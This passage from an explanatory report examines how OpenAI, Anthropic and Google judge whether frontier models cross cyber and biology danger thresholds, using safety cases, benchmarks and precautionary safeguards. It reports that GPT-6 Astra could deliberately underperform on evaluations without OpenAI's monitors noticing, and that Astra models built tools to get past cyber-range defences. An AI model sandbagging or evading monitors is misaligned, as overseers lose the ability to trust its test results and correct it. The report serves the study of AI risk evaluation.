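The institute plans to fill some of the known gaps. The next version of Zero Energy will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it, and in April AISI said it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Methods that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. In Zero Energy, both Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools to get past the defences, behaviour the institute had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

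## How developers decide when benchmarks cannot rule a danger out

No set of tests covers every attack, so a developer that wants to call a model safe has to argue from the attacks it tested to the ones it didn't. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what one might look like for cyberattacks.

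Their template is for an inability argument, which claims that a model can't do serious harm even with no safeguards. This is the strongest form of a rule-out because the developer has to write down every step and what supports it.

### The steps of an inability argument

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists the ways the model could cause serious harm, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer can concentrate on the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that is no help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
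2. **Proxy tasks.** In the worked example, these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark based on how well people of different skill levels do. The model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
3. **Test settings.** The developer decides how to run the tests. The model might work alone with tools, work with some human help, or advise a person who does the work.
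4. **Results.** The model scores below the pass mark in every setting, and the developer shows that it tried hard enough to get the best out of the model.

Each step replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about something easier to measure. This works only if the tests and the conditions resemble real attacks, and the developer also has to show that they do.

| Claim | Support that Goemans and colleagues suggest |
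|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest ways to cause harm | Earlier research and outside experts |
| The tasks predict success in real attacks | Experiments with people, and expert opinion |
| The pass mark matches the skill of real attackers | Experiments with people, and expert opinion |
| The test settings match how attackers would use the model | Expert opinion |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results, checked by independent reviewers |
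| The developer got the best out of the model | Records of the tests, fine-tuning and outside audits |
| Nothing else about the tasks or the elicitation could mislead | None, since the template assumes it |

A benchmark score directly supports only one of the seven claims. The others rest mostly on expert judgement, and Goemans and colleagues name several ways that judgement could go wrong. Testers may choose tasks that the model is bad at because the company wants to release it. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Governments keep some attack methods secret, and a state with a private collection of vulnerabilities could fine-tune a stolen model better than its developer did. A low pass mark partly protects against these last errors but causes more false alarms.

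The template also doesn't try to test for entirely new kinds of attack. For those, the developer promises to watch how people use the model after release and to withdraw it if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm might come too quickly for this to prevent it, and that a company has strong reasons not to switch off its own product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

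They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions assign probabilities. Moderate doubts about individual claims can add up to much more doubt about the whole argument. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the first six claims, and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 53% chance that all six were true. The chance that the model is safe could be higher, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

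A developer that wanted to use a repair benchmark here would also have to claim that any model able to attack would do well at repair. Several models have already been much better at attack than at repair, so this claim would probably be the weakest part of the argument.

One of the supports has since weakened. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could deliberately underperform for strategic reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A developer therefore can't rely on its monitors to catch deliberate underperformance. The tests don't show that the model would underperform by choice, because OpenAI had told it to evade monitoring in most of them.

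### OpenAI stops waiting for a threshold

OpenAI began taking precautions before it thought any of its models had High cyber capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it decided to plan and evaluate as though each new model could have High capability.

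This was a response to the speed of improvement, not to any particular percentage. After a rise of 49 points in three months, the next model could easily go from well below a threshold to well above it, and a company that waited for the score would have to build its safeguards after the model existed. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, without proof that it had reached that level.

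The same thing happened more quickly at the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. In the announcement, it mentioned several days of test results and expert opinions but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

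On 1 September, after taking precautions for more than three weeks, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with safeguards it considered sufficient.

### What each test of Astra added

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets the official fix and a description of the flaw, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. A marking program checks for 16 signs of progress and combines the results of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

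The benchmark tests a narrower skill than the threshold describes, since the agent doesn't have to discover the flaws. OpenAI also suspected contamination. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The marking program gave it full credit. An attacker could do the same to an unpatched system, so the success still matters, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would do against flaws it had never seen.

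OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. But the drop from 100% to the 39.0% that noze reported may overstate the role of memory, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success, while the original benchmark also gives credit for partial progress.

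The most important result from the internal version was that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on the tasks. The benchmark's makers had designed it to test known flaws, but these two successes were direct evidence on zero-days, which the first part of the Critical threshold is about.

OpenAI also ran SRE-Bench, in which agents must work out what a program does without its source code. The benchmark uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. In a new internal test with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI itself uses, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. OpenAI had already retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it.

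In the expert-led assessments, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used, well-defended browser and a widely used, well-defended operating system. Specialists watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they couldn't offer hints or steer the work. Astra could search the web and split the job among up to 64 helper agents. It succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They had it try the public release, and it succeeded again after another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system in less than 12 hours.

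These assessments covered only two targets and produced no percentage, but they matched the wording of the threshold most closely because the systems were real and hardened, the flaws were unknown, and nobody guided the model. The browser test also shows what experts can add to automated marking, since a program that checked only whether the attack worked would have accepted the first success.

OpenAI had to judge whether the results met its threshold, because the threshold requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened systems. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's own results, because Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's assessments ran for many hours with web access and dozens of helpers.

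OpenAI's conclusion is fairly convincing, because it relies on successes. The automated scores contributed much less to it than the two expert assessments. The system card gives a numerical threshold for each of its biology tests but for none of its cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell what score would have counted as Critical. None of the cyber tests measured Astra's ability to repair flaws, either. OpenAI had Astra write patches for the flaws it had just found, but only after the expert assessments.

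### A rule-out in the same document

OpenAI still uses benchmark scores to rule dangers out in biology. It assessed Astra against four tests for the Critical biological and chemical threshold, which concerns helping experts create new threats. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in that field.

The company reported results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so that low scores wouldn't just reflect refusals. For a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, it argued that the task is easier than open-ended biological design, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the dangerous version. Goemans and colleagues use the same reasoning when they tell developers to start with the easiest harmful scenarios.

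However, OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary. For three of the four tests, it set them partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it said choosing them was difficult. On the test where Astra came closest to the threshold, it scored 0.528 against 0.600. These scores are lower bounds too, so ruling the danger out depends on OpenAI's judgement that better elicitation wouldn't close the gap.

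Refusals had a large effect on the tests for High, the lower capability threshold. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, well short of the 80% threshold. It had refused many, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Three of the four tests at this level exceeded their thresholds, so, as a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High.

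### Anthropic replaces tests with arguments

Anthropic stopped using fixed tests earlier than OpenAI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company stopped using evaluations specified in advance in October 2024. It had found that such tests might miss new risks or flag models far below the real threshold, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. After that, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

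On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's update log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

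The company had added safeguards anyway, but it had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. A company's announcement that it can't be sure whether its model is dangerous is much less persuasive.

In the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It does promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

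Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research remains ambiguous, even though the company revised the definition in April and again in July. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The policy's table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks. Anthropic had never set a formal cyber threshold, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the old policy listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. The February revision dropped the references to them without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so it may still restrict a model's cyber skills for other reasons, but the table would not oblige it to respond to a result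 like Astra's.

The revision also removed the suggestion that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Williams and Freund still came to view the revision more favourably on closer reading, because the old commitment had an escape clause, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

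They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive measures. Strict thresholds can therefore make a company's reports about its own models less reliable, but a threshold without consequences loses much of its purpose.

### Google keeps an alert and a margin

Google has kept more of its original system. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an attempt to connect test results to harm from cyberattacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It worked with specialists to estimate what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of the work AI could take over. It then used the model's results on security challenges to estimate how much money the model would save an attacker.

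Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's test, but it solved none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. A company with only the older challenges would have seen a nearly perfect score and had no basis for that conclusion. Thirteen failures are still weak evidence, because a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would fail all 13 more than 5% of the time. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

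Google applies a safety margin when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, to allow for weaknesses in its tests and its understanding of the threats. If it can't rule out that a model has reached one, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards, but it can later remove the label. Google at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that the model hadn't.

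Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for those weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had revised its framework in between. Google says the new version better matches real-world harm. That may be true, but outsiders would struggle to tell a more accurate threshold from a more lenient one. Here too, Google kept the safeguards.

In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels, which call for some precautions before a model reaches the main thresholds. The new tier covers weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks. Google's next major model came with a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate sections on elicitation, independent testing and, for weapons, deliberate underperformance. These are largely the doubts that developers have to resolve before they can use a low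 score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### How much doubt is enough?

All three companies have added safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. This rule suits the evidence that tests can provide, because high scores and a few striking successes are enough to create serious doubt, and nobody has to choose an exact percentage. It is also quick to apply. OpenAI acted on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, whereas Anthropic's laboratory trial was out of date before it ended.

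If every evaluation gives only a lower bound, no result can completely rule out Critical capability, so a company that took the rule literally could never clear a capable model. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. In practice, "cannot rule out" must mean something like "there is a serious chance", and the companies haven't agreed on how large that chance has to be.

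The person who decides how much doubt is enough to require safeguards works for the company that will pay for them. Anthropic saw this incentive problem in its old policy, and a rule based on doubt doesn't solve it. OpenAI's decision on Astra, which delayed its most capable model, is some evidence that a company will make a decision that costs it money. But a company may also gain from telling customers that its model is this powerful, and one decision doesn't show what another company would do with weaker evidence and a closer competitor.

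Precaution can also make a label less useful. If a company presumes that every new model is High, the label, like a saturated benchmark, no longer distinguishes between models. Astra has now reached the higher of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, so those thresholds can't distinguish it from a more dangerous successor.

Restricting access to a model most directly hurts defenders. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they judge cyber risks. When OpenAI released Astra, it at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work.

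Companies can reduce this drawback by deciding who gets access as well as what the model will do. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first gave Argon to a select group of trusted defenders, without the usual restrictions. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. OpenAI planned to widen access through a similar programme. This is a sensible compromise, but it helps only the organisations that a company knows and has approved. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have to wait for access, even though attackers can target that program too.

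Anthropic's policy says it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. For now, the policy requires an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until this changes.
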